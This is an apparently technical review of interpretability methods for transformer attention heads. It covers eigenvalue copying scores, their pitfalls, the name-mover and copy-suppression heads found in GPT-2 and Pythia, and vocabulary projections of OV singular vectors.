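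With the tokens in the order of the table, the eigenvectors are (2, 1, −3) for eigenvalue 3, (1, 0, −1) for eigenvalue 2 and (3, 0, −1) for eigenvalue 0. To find what the head does with "France", write that token as a mixture of them:

(1, 0, 0) = ½ (3, 0, −1) − ½ (1, 0, −1)

The head maps the first part to zero and doubles the second, which leaves (−1, 0, 1). "France" contains a negative amount of the eigenvector for 2, even though that eigenvector has a positive weight on "France", because the last two eigenvectors are only 27 degrees apart and the mixture has to subtract one from the other. Elhage and colleagues explain in a note that such amounts come from inverting the matrix of eigenvectors and can differ a lot from the projections onto each eigenvector separately.

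A matrix is normal if it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If a normal matrix has only real eigenvalues, none of them negative, then no token can lower its own logit. With eigenvectors v_k of length 1, the effect of token t on itself is

M_tt = λ₁ (v₁ at t)² + λ₂ (v₂ at t)² + …

and no term in the sum is negative. A non-normal matrix has no such guarantee, and nothing in the design of a head makes its matrix normal, since W_V and W_O are separate weights. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) overlooks this when it concludes from real, positive eigenvalues that an OV matrix is symmetric and positive definite. The implication holds only in the other direction, as the table above shows.

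Eigenvalues are most informative about a matrix that is applied many times, but a head applies its OV matrix only once. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured how misleading eigenvalues can be for a different matrix, the attention pattern. Li averaged the patterns of all the heads in each layer, multiplied the averages across layers, and computed how much of the difference between positions survived. In three language models, the estimate from eigenvalues was too small by factors of 7 million to 130 billion. Those figures do not carry over to OV matrices, but eigenvalues can mislead there for the same algebraic reason.

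The "France" example is less serious than it looks, because part of the head's output is the same whichever token it attends to. This part is the average of the three columns, (−5/3, 1, 2/3), and it acts as a fixed bias because attention weights sum to one. Subtracting it from each column leaves the eigenvalues at 3, 2 and 0 and changes the diagonal to 2/3, 2 and 7/3. So attending to "France" raises its logit compared with attending to an average token, as the positive eigenvalues suggest.

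Other cases survive the subtraction. In this one the columns already average to zero:

| | attending to "colour" | attending to "color" | attending to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in logit of "colour" | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| change in logit of "color" | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| change in logit of "the" | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The only nonzero eigenvalue is 6, so the score is again 1. The head reads both spellings the same way and always writes the American one. It copies on average, but what it does with "colour" is closer to translation. Trained heads also have such exceptions. In *An induction head in disguise*, a blog post about a small character-level model, only one head stood out as copying, with a score of 0.615; the next highest score was 0.35. The top head's diagonal was positive for many characters, including opening brackets and quotation marks, but negative for closing brackets.

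Non-normality also makes eigenvalues sensitive to small changes. *Around the circular law* (Bordenave and Chafaï, 2011) gives an example that is easy to restate in terms of tokens. Suppose a head maps each of 64 tokens to the one before it, with strength 1, and maps the first token to zero. All the eigenvalues are zero. If the first token instead raises the logit of the last by one-millionth, all 64 eigenvalues jump to an absolute value of about 0.81, the 64th root of a millionth. Meanwhile, 63 of the singular values stay at 1 and the other rises from zero to a millionth. The copying score, which was undefined, becomes zero. A tiny change to a head can therefore change all its eigenvalues substantially, though this example is about as non-normal as a matrix can be.

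### Shifts that softmax ignores

The next failure does not need non-normality. Take two tokens and a head that adds 1 to the logit of whichever it attends to and subtracts 1 from the other:

| | attending to "he" | attending to "she" |
|---|---|---|
| change in logit of "he" | 1 | −1 |
| change in logit of "she" | −1 | 1 |

The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and its score is 1. Subtracting 5 from every entry changes the rows to (−4, −6) and (−6, −4). The head now lowers both logits by an extra 5 whatever it attends to, which leaves every prediction the same. But the eigenvalues are now −10 and 2, and the score is −8/12, or about −0.67. An analyst would classify the first version as a copying head and the second as mostly anti-copying.

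A large vocabulary makes this worse. When the columns of a circuit sum to zero, subtracting a number s from every entry adds an eigenvalue of −ns, where n is the number of tokens. In the example, n is 2 and s is 5, so the added eigenvalue is −10. With 50,000 tokens, lowering every logit by 0.001 adds an eigenvalue of −50, which could outweigh the rest of the spectrum.

The remedy is to subtract each column's mean from that column before computing anything. In the weights, this means centring the unembedding by subtracting the average row of W_U from every row. Circuits that differ only by a shift then become the same matrix and get the same score. TransformerLens centres W_U by default for the same reason; according to the documentation in *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, centring makes analysts less likely to be misled by components that add something to every logit. The library also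 has a loading function that skips all such processing, and anyone who uses it, or takes the weights from elsewhere, has to centre W_U separately.

A second benefit of centring is that the score no longer depends on anything the head writes regardless of which token it attends to. This is why subtracting the average column did not change the eigenvalues in the "France" example. Once every column sums to zero, so does every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, because it is proportional to something the head outputs. Adding a fixed column b to every column then changes the matrix's product with that eigenvector by b times the sum of the eigenvector's entries, which is zero, so the eigenvalue stays the same.

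Shifts also affect the diagonal and the trace. In the two-token example, the trace goes from 2 to −8. *ReDeEP* treats a positive trace as indicating more positive than negative eigenvalues, and a negative trace as indicating the reverse, so the shift would reverse that estimate too. Shifts do not affect comparisons within a column, because adding the same number to every entry leaves their order unchanged. McDougall and colleagues used such a comparison to look for suppression in L10H7. Under their criterion, a suppressing head's diagonal entries should consistently be the most negative in their columns.

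### Small eigenvalues beside large singular values

A head with only one singular direction has the matrix

M = σ u vᵀ

where v is the direction it reads, u the direction it writes, both of length 1, and σ the strength. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is σ cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and v. The copying score divides this number by its own absolute value, so the result is +1 if θ is below 90 degrees and −1 if it is above, however close to 90 it is.

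For example, suppose a head responds only to "France". It raises "Paris" by 4, lowers "the" by 4.04, and raises "France" by 0.04. The head mainly promotes "Paris" and barely copies "France", but its only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.04, so its score is 1. If the effect on "France" were −0.04 and that on "the" −3.96, the score would be −1. The same degenerate case arises with a related measure. *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* (Feng and Li, 2026) tests whether applying W_OV twice gives a multiple of applying it once, W_OV² ≈ αW_OV. Every rank-one matrix passes this test automatically unless all its eigenvalues are zero.

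The score has lost the size of the eigenvalues relative to the head's whole action, and singular values can restore it. An inequality due to Weyl, which Bordenave and Chafaï state in a general form, implies that

Σ_k |λ_k| ≤ Σ_k σ_k

with equality for normal matrices. The ratio of the first sum to the second therefore lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the head mostly writes along the directions it reads, and close to 0 when the eigenvalues are a small residue of an action that goes elsewhere. For the last head the singular value is 5.69, so the ratio is 0.007, a clear warning that its score of 1 means little. The ratio is offered here as an illustration and is not an established measure. It also can't detect shifts: the matrix with rows (−4, −6) and (−6, −4) is symmetric, so its ratio is 1.

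Whether a ratio counts as low depends on the head's shape. If W_O and W_V in GPT-2 small had random entries, the directions a head reads would barely overlap with those it writes, and the ratio for W_OV would be about 0.2 by a rough calculation. The singular values of a circuit AB can also be computed from just a 64 × 64 matrix, because their squares are the eigenvalues of AᵀA BBᵀ.

Feng and Li report that in six models of 2.8 to 235 billion parameters, 4% to 8% of heads come close to satisfying W_OV² = αW_OV. If this relation held exactly and W_OV had its full rank of 64, all 64 nonzero eigenvalues would equal α, and the W_OV version of the copying score would be exactly +1 or −1. Feng and Li stress that such heads need not copy tokens, nor read and write the same directions. In seven model families whose heads share value matrices, they split each of these heads into a part that returns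 what it reads and a part that writes into directions it does not read. The second part contributes nothing to the eigenvalues, but accounts for 37% to 55% of the squared Frobenius norm in the median head, depending on the model. If the relation were exact, the ratio of the two sums would be at least √(1 − 0.55), or about 0.67. These heads are therefore very different from the 0.007 example, but a score near 1 could still leave out half of what they write.

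### What counts as copying

Some of the disagreement between score and behaviour arises because "copying" can mean promoting the same word or promoting words that share a property with it. Elhage and colleagues saw heads in somewhat larger models that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense. Suppose a model has the tokens "cat", "dog", "cats" and "dogs", and a head of size 1. Attending to either plural raises the logits of both plurals by 1 and lowers those of both singulars by 1, and attending to a singular does the reverse. The head's one nonzero eigenvalue is 4, and it copies plurality perfectly, but it doesn't copy words, since attending to "cats" promotes "dogs" as much as "cats".

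Elhage and colleagues considered two alternatives to the eigenvalues. One is the diagonal. The other is how often a randomly chosen token raises its own logit more than any other, or is at least among the k most raised, to allow for variants with a different capital or space. They doubted that any of these fully captured the idea that a matrix's main behaviour is copying. The small examples show where the three part ways:

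| Head | Eigenvalue score | Σ\|λ\| / Σσ | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens that raise their own logit most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France", "the", "Paris" | 1 | 0.61 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| "colour" to "color" | 1 | 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| "France" to "Paris", with a trace of "France" | 1 | 0.007 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Plurality | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 (all tied) |
| Each token raises itself by 4 and the next by 3, and lowers the third by 7 | 0.57 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

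The plurality head would almost always fail an own-token test in a real vocabulary. If 10,000 plural words tied for first place, a given one would be among the top 10 one time in a thousand. This head does show up on the diagonal, but the diagonal can't be used to tell it apart from a head that copies individual words. In the last row, every token raises itself more than it raises any other token, yet the eigenvalues are complex and the score is a moderate 0.57. So a head can copy every token by the strictest test and still have no real positive eigenvalues, which weakens the claim that copying requires them.

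These measures can diverge only so far in a centred circuit, because the eigenvalues and the diagonal have the same sum. If every token raises its own logit most, each diagonal entry is the largest in a column that averages zero. No diagonal entry can then be negative, so their sum and the eigenvalue score can't be negative either. All three measures can also miss the same head. Elhage and colleagues counted turning " Ralph" into "alph" as copying, but a head that does only this has a zero diagonal and zero eigenvalues, and " Ralph" is not among the tokens it raises.

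Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue score despite these doubts, because positive spectra are unlikely to arise by chance and the score agreed with manual inspection and with the other definitions. The argument from chance is very strong for a head of size 64 but much weaker for tiny heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* describes the spectra of heads of size 4 as significantly asymmetric, but at that size the scores of random matrices would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4.

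Training can produce one-signed spectra for reasons other than copying, so ruling out chance also does not establish copying. Feng and Li scrambled how each head connects its read directions to its write directions, keeping the singular values and both sets of directions fixed. The approximate relation W_OV² ≈ αW_OV then disappeared, with their median measure of fit, on a scale from 0 to 1, falling from 0.336 to about 0.0001 across 7,304 heads. This shows that training creates the pattern. But in their models with at least 13 billion parameters, α was negative in 69% to 76% of the heads that fit the relation closely, which is the opposite of copying.

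The agreement with manual inspection is better evidence, since someone reading the table would notice a head that turned "colour" into "color". Both that inspection and the behavioural comparison by Olsson and colleagues covered small attention-only models. For a larger model, computing the diagonal is a quick substitute that identifies which tokens are the exceptions. An ordinary computer can do this for a head in GPT-2 small in about a second. It takes about 5 billion multiplications, nearly all of them to project the embeddings and unembeddings down to length 64.

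## How have copying, name-mover and copy-suppression heads been identified?

Researchers found the best-known copying heads in GPT-2 small by changing the model's activations to see which heads mattered, and examined the weights afterwards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes one kind of sentence and found 26 heads involved. Much of the later work on these types of head builds on this paper.

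### The indirect object identification task

A typical test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The missing word is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to pick the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, each a single token, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time and assigned it an average probability of 49%.

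Their account of the mechanism has three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and write a signal that steers later attention away from that name. Finally, the name-mover heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its logit.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, so they first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. Simply deleting a head can't show this, because the deletion also changes the input of every later head. Path patching separates the routes. To test one head's direct effect:

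1. Run the model on an IOI sentence, and on a version with three unrelated names in which no name repeats. Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, but give the head under test its output from the other sentence. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute.
3. See how much the logit difference changes.

Since the other heads' outputs can't change, any effect must have reached the logits directly or through MLPs. The same method can test how one head affects another. The researcher records, say, the later head's queries in step 2, then inserts them into one more run and lets everything downstream recompute. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

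Only a few heads had large direct effects. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally raise it towards the right answer, "Mary". Patching L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased it, so these two normally lower it. The first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote along that name's unembedding direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore called these three name-mover heads, and L10H7 and L11H10 negative name movers.

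### The copy score

These experiments covered only IOI sentences. To check whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues turned to the OV matrices and computed a copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it paid all its attention to that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get logits.
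4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored under 20%. For the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so a sample passes if the name is among the five tokens that the head lowers most. Both heads scored 98%, while an average head scored 12%.

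This token-recovery score does not use eigenvalues and resembles the top-k test that Elhage and colleagues considered as an alternative to them. Five tokens are one ten-thousandth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so passing by chance is very unlikely. The pass rate is also easier to interpret than an average of cosines.

The test covers only names, whereas the eigenvalue copying score covers the whole matrix. Suppose that 8 of a head's 64 eigenvalues are 1 and belong to directions that distinguish names, while half of the other 56 are 1 and half are −1. The head could copy every name, but its eigenvalue score would be 8/64, or about 0.13. The plurality head described earlier, by contrast, has an eigenvalue score of 1 but would almost never pass this test. Like the eigenvalue score, the token-recovery score does not measure how strongly a head writes, because the final layer normalisation rescales the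 head's output.

Reversing the sign of an OV matrix reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so a single eigenvalue score from −1 to 1 covers both copying and suppression. A token-recovery score is never negative, so each head requires one score for copying and another for suppression. A head that turns countries into capitals would have low values for both token-recovery scores.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, then used the weights to confirm what they do. The copy score alone would probably not have identified the same three heads, because other heads in GPT-2 small also copy names. The score also doesn't show which name a head will copy. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with ones that pointed to the wrong name. With their OV matrices unchanged, the name movers then attended to "John" and copied it, and the logit difference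 went from 3.55 to −3.16.

### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over, and they selected eight of these and called them backup name movers.

The eight heads don't all behave the same way. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like ordinary name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while L11H2 favours "John". Wang and colleagues describe L9H7 in two incompatible ways, as copying the second "John" and as attending to it but writing negatively. The count of eight depends on a cut-off they chose arbitrarily.

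Backup heads are a problem for any method that removes one component and measures the damage. This is a reason to examine the weights, because a head's OV matrix is the same whether or not the head is in use. But the OV matrix alone can't show that a head will start to matter when three others stop working, because that depends on how the head's attention responds to them.

The backup heads also raised doubts about whether the circuit was complete. The 26-head circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. But a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs, and that circuits extracted from individual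 prompts fall into several families.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions to avoid a high loss when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and described its behavior more generally as copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the context, L10H7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and L10H7 lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

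The weights support both halves of this description. For the OV half, McDougall and colleagues computed W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E), the full OV circuit with the effective embedding, and ranked the entries in each column. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the 10 most suppressed when the head attended to it, and for 98.9% it was in the lowest 5% of its column. The least suppressed tokens were mostly function words such as " of", " that" and " the", which there is little reason to copy.

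For the QK half, they computed

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

The rows of this table correspond to tokens the model might be predicting at the current position, and the columns to tokens L10H7 might attend to. If the head attends to earlier occurrences of the token the model is predicting, the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true of 95.7% of rows.

A large diagonal might only mean that the head matches each token with itself, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. McDougall and colleagues checked this by using the effective embedding for the queries as well as the keys. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower, so the head seems to respond to predictions. The test also distinguishes L10H7 from the name movers, for which the best median rank of the diagonal entries was 561.

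To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else from its direct effect on the logits. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. As a baseline, they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average.

| What they kept of L10H7's direct effect | Share of the effect explained |
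|---|---|
| From each attended token, only the part that lowers that token's own logit | 81.1% |
| Only the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |

The second restriction behind the 76.9% figure uses the model's actual predictions and keeps the head's own attention weights, so it is much looser than a calculation from the QK matrix. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the query along each token's unembedding, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61%. The result also depends on the measure, as copy suppression explained 82% of the head's net effect on the loss but only 45% of the absolute changes in loss. The restrictions preserved over half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although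 L10H7 had the highest figure. The evidence that L10H7 suppresses what it attends to is therefore stronger than the evidence about exactly when it does so.

L10H7 often suppresses a group of related words. In 42% of the cases where it attended strongly to a token in web text, that token was among the 10 most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" for "prisons" or the same word with different capitalization or spacing. A test that required the exact token to come first would miss these cases. Eigenvectors describe this behavior better, because an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue can represent a set of tokens that suppress one another.

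It is less clear why models develop such heads. Removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the idea of hedging. McDougall and colleagues warn that this change in confidence could be a side effect of a head that formed to correct naive copying. The head reduces the loss on average, but it worsens almost as many individual predictions as it improves.

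Copy suppression explains part of the puzzle of the backup heads. With the name movers gone, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 attend to her name less and suppress it less. Together they account for 39% of the recovery after the knockout. Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name when the name movers promote it and more when they do not. McDougall and colleagues found both patterns in the weights. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, they took 141 names and calculated

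MLP₀(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

with W_OV from the name mover and W_QK from the later head. This table gives the later head's attention score for each name after the name mover has copied a name. Its diagonal entries rank high for negative heads and low for backup heads.

However, removing the unembedding direction from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads, so these heads must respond to something that a table of tokens does not capture. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be necessary for copy suppression, since McDougall and colleagues found weaker examples of copy suppression in EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

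### What negative eigenvalues have to do with suppression

Since a head that writes the exact reverse of what it reads has a copying score of −1, suppression should produce negative eigenvalues.

McDougall and colleagues report no eigenvalues for L10H7, but their OV result implies that its copying score, computed with the effective embedding, is almost certainly negative. They used centred weights, so each column of the table averages zero, and an entry among the 10 lowest of 50,000 is almost certain to be negative. The diagonal entries are therefore negative for the great majority of tokens. These entries have the same sum as the eigenvalues, so the score must also be negative unless a small minority of tokens have very large positive entries. The result does not show how close the score is to −1, which also depends on complex eigenvalues and on any positive ones that partly cancel the rest.

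In the small sequence-predicting transformer of *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, the second-layer heads with the eigenvalues of negative copying heads have QK circuits that resemble a positive identity matrix. They attend to vectors similar to the current one and subtract them. L10H7 has roughly the same combination, with a positive diagonal in its QK table and a negative one in its OV table, but its QK table compares the model's prediction with the context.

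Negative eigenvalues alone do not identify a copy-suppression head, because they do not show where the head attends. A head that attends to the current position and deletes information could have the same spectrum. The many heads with negative α that Feng and Li found in larger models might suppress copied words, but showing this would require a QK test or an experiment on real text.

### GPT-2 medium

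Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the IOI analysis in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They again used path patching and found all the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described, including name movers such as L15H14, L16H15 and L18H5 in the last third of the model.

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium both have heads that suppress the name they attend to, but these heads have opposite effects on the task. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" and make the right answer less likely. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative head, L19H1, attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which helps the model answer correctly. L19H1 was the most important head in the path-patching results. The sign of an OV matrix's eigenvalues could not have predicted whether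 a head would help or hurt.

Merullo and colleagues then tried a task with different wording, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in the two tasks' circuits, 25 were in both, including most of the name movers. These shared name movers evidently copy colours as well as names, which supports the view that copying is a general property of their OV matrices.

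GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and L19H1 spent most of its attention on the first token, which often means that a head is inactive. When Merullo and colleagues forced L19H1 to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, it lowered both colours' logits and accuracy rose to 78.1%. The same intervention on three inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and combining the two gave 93.7%. The L19H1 result is good evidence that the head's OV matrix suppresses the tokens it attends to, because the experimenters changed only where the head attended.

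One of the inhibition heads, L12H3, shows that classifying heads by sign alone can be misleading. It also writes in the opposite direction to the colours it attends to, so a vocabulary-based test might class it as a suppressing head. But its direct effect on the logits is too small to explain the improvement. It works mainly by changing where the name movers attend. After the intervention on the inhibition heads, the name movers paid less attention to the wrong colours.

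McDougall and colleagues applied their QK test to every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name on IOI. So the weights can help find suppression heads in a new model, at least one from the same family.

### Pythia models across size and training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed these heads through training. They extracted circuits from Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved at many stages of training over 300 billion tokens. They counted a head as a name mover if it scored above 10% on Wang and colleagues' copy score and ablating it reduced the logit difference. The 10% threshold is very loose compared with the 95% scored by GPT-2 small's name movers, so the method relies heavily on ablation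 to exclude irrelevant heads.

Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, during or just before the models learned the IOI task. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period, though at more varied speeds and strengths. In the circuits of models with at least 160 million parameters, the two types accounted for over 70% of the direct effect on the answer. The copy-suppression heads helped, as L19H1 does in GPT-2 medium. When they acted, the models already strongly predicted both names, and the heads lowered the prediction for the name that had occurred more often.

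Individual heads were less stable than the mechanism. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads compensated, and performance on the task held steady. A copy score therefore describes a head at one point in training, and a published list of copying heads may not apply to the same model after further training.

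The division into name movers and negative heads may not hold in larger models. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying on ordinary text, most clearly L26H28 and L30H24. These heads had much smaller direct effects than L10H7. On IOI sentences, they saw no split between heads that favour the right name and heads that oppose it. They suggest that larger models spread the same behaviour over more heads and may solve IOI in some other way.

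### Copying heads in newer models

Recent work on open models tends to identify copying heads by intervention or by their attention, and seldom by eigenvalues. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* ranks the heads of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B by how much they cause the model to copy a token, and separately by how much they cause it to copy a concept. Some heads are in the top 64 on both lists. The causal scores correlate with where the heads attend, but too loosely for attention to be a good substitute for the causal test.

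Causal searches also vary from run to run. Makou and colleagues used an automated version of patching to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy the next token of a repeated sequence, and they varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed considerably, even between repeated searches under the same conditions, but worked about equally well on all the token sets. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of shared connections was enough for at least 99% of circuit performance. A head missing from one published circuit may therefore still be a copying head. A score computed from the weights is the same every time, but it can't establish that the model uses the head.

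Newer methods can also examine a head's QK and OV matrices separately. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, breaks down a head's attention and output into interactions between features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognisable concepts. One head in the article seemed to be an imprecise induction head, because it matched line endings by similar sounds. All the imprecision was in the QK matrix. The largest OV term mapped a line break to the prediction of a line break, exactly as in literal copying. A test of the OV matrix alone would therefore group this head with ordinary induction heads, which would be correct as a description of what the head writes.

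The token-recovery test is also easy to adapt. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) uses the same top-five rule to look for heads that output the next number in a sequence, checking for the input's successor instead of the input itself. Elhelo and Geva's MAPS method extends the idea to many other relations. The eigenvalue score can't be adapted this way because it only compares a direction with itself.

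### Have the two scores been compared?

There appears to be no published comparison of the eigenvalue copying score and the token-recovery score on the same heads, although the materials for one exist for GPT-2 small. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* plots eigenvalue scores for all 144 heads but does not compare them with Wang and colleagues' results. The only head it picks out is L11H11, which is not one of the main or backup name movers. Wang and colleagues validated the name movers without eigenvalues and, for lack of time, did not analyse the weights of the circuit's induction heads. The closest substitute is Olsson and colleagues' comparison of eigenvalue scores with behaviour in small attention-only models.

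The two sets of published numbers can't be compared fairly as they stand, because Wang and colleagues used the residual stream after the first MLP layer and tested only names, while the notebook uses either W_OV alone or the original embedding and includes every token. A better comparison would compute both scores from the effective embedding with a centred W_U, and run the token-recovery test on the whole vocabulary as well as on names. If a name mover scored high on names but only moderately on eigenvalues, the full-vocabulary result would help show whether it copies names in particular or whether the eigenvalue score missed more general copying.

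## What do the singular vectors of OV matrices show when projected onto the vocabulary?

A copying score can indicate that a head copies its input, but not whether it handles names, places or punctuation. Researchers project the singular vectors of the head's OV matrix onto the vocabulary to try to find this out from the weights.

### From whole matrices to single directions

Researchers projected weights onto the vocabulary before they projected singular vectors. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) proposed projecting every weight matrix in a transformer, and worked mostly with GPT-2 medium. For an attention head, their method gives a token-to-token table much like the full OV circuit.

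Two of their results suggest that such projections are meaningful. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and projecting the changes in its weights gave words that express opinions about films. They also projected the weights of two BERT models trained from different random starting weights, and each layer of one aligned well with the same layer of the other.

Dar and colleagues also divided each head into 64 "subheads". Each subhead is the product of one column of W_O and the matching row of W_V, and the subheads sum to W_OV. The subheads depend on the arbitrary choice of factors W_O and W_V, whereas the singular value decomposition depends only on their product.

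In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI company Conjecture, combined the two ideas. They had noticed that most individual neurons project to jumbled lists of tokens, and they wanted a better unit of analysis. For an OV matrix, their method works as follows:

1. Decompose W_OV into σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …, with 64 terms for a head of size 64.
2. Choose a term k, and either its read direction v_k or its write direction u_k.
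3. Multiply that direction by the unembedding W_U, which gives one number per token.
4. List the tokens with the highest numbers, and separately those with the lowest.

The last step needs both lists because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Negating both u_k and v_k leaves the matrix unchanged, so which direction counts as positive depends on the software. If the attended vector has a component a along v_k, the head adds aσ_k u_k, scaled by the attention weight, to the residual stream. This promotes the first list over the second when a is positive and does the reverse when a is negative.

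For a write direction, W_U u_k gives the head's direct effect on the logits, apart from the final layer normalisation. Centring W_U does not change the lists, because it subtracts the same number from every token's entry. Read directions are harder to interpret this way. In GPT-2, where W_U is the transpose of W_E, W_U v_k shows how strongly each token's original embedding would activate the direction. For a late head, using the effective embedding, v_kᵀ MLP₀(W_E), would probably give a better list.

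### Which side is V?

Whether V holds read or write directions depends on a paper's convention. With column vectors, a head computes W_O W_V x, and in the decomposition UΣVᵀ the columns of V are the read directions. With row vectors, the head computes x W_V W_O. The matrix is then the transpose, so U and V swap roles and the columns of V are the write directions. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) and *From Weights to Concepts* both use row vectors.

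Some papers leave it unclear whether the vectors they unembed are directions a head reads or directions it writes. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which applies the method to heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, writes the decomposition as W_O W_V = USV and unembeds V. Taken literally, with column vectors, this formula makes V the directions a head reads, but the paper describes the results as the tokens a head most encodes. Millidge and Black also unembed V and discuss the results as directions the head writes, but they do not state the order in which they multiplied the matrices.

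In any implementation, applying the OV matrix to a singular vector as the model would shows whether it is a read or a write direction. A read direction v_k becomes σ_k u_k, which has length σ_k, while a write direction generally does not. Confusing the two matters little for a head that copies exactly, but it would make a head that maps countries to capitals appear to map capitals to countries.

### The lists in GPT-2 medium

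Millidge and Black's best OV examples come from late layers of GPT-2 medium.

| Head | Theme of the head | Themes of single directions |
|---|---|---|
| L22H10 | reading, writing and media | writing; recordings; journals and newspapers; Twitter |
| L22H15 | groups and organisations | playing; musicians and film-makers; teams |
| L22H8 | places | countries and cities; computer operating systems |
| L22H3 | none apparent | cold; rain; dogs and other animals; fire |
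| L19H5 | law | lawsuits; prisons; insurance; marriage |

A head usually had a broad subject, and each of its singular vectors covered a narrower aspect of it. Some heads were much less clear. In L22H2, a few directions related to punctuation and others seemed to have no theme.

The first singular vector, which has the largest singular value, was usually an exception as well. It had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. In L22H3, the rare end included fragments such as "GoldMagikarp", which a reader of the work recognised as part of a very infrequent token. A direction like this might help a head adjust how common the predicted words are, but it does not reveal what the head is about.

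In several heads, the tokens at the two ends of a singular vector were opposites. The clearest case was in L22H3, with fire at one end and ice at the other. Millidge and Black suggest that a model can store such a pair efficiently along one direction because a text about fire is seldom also about ice.

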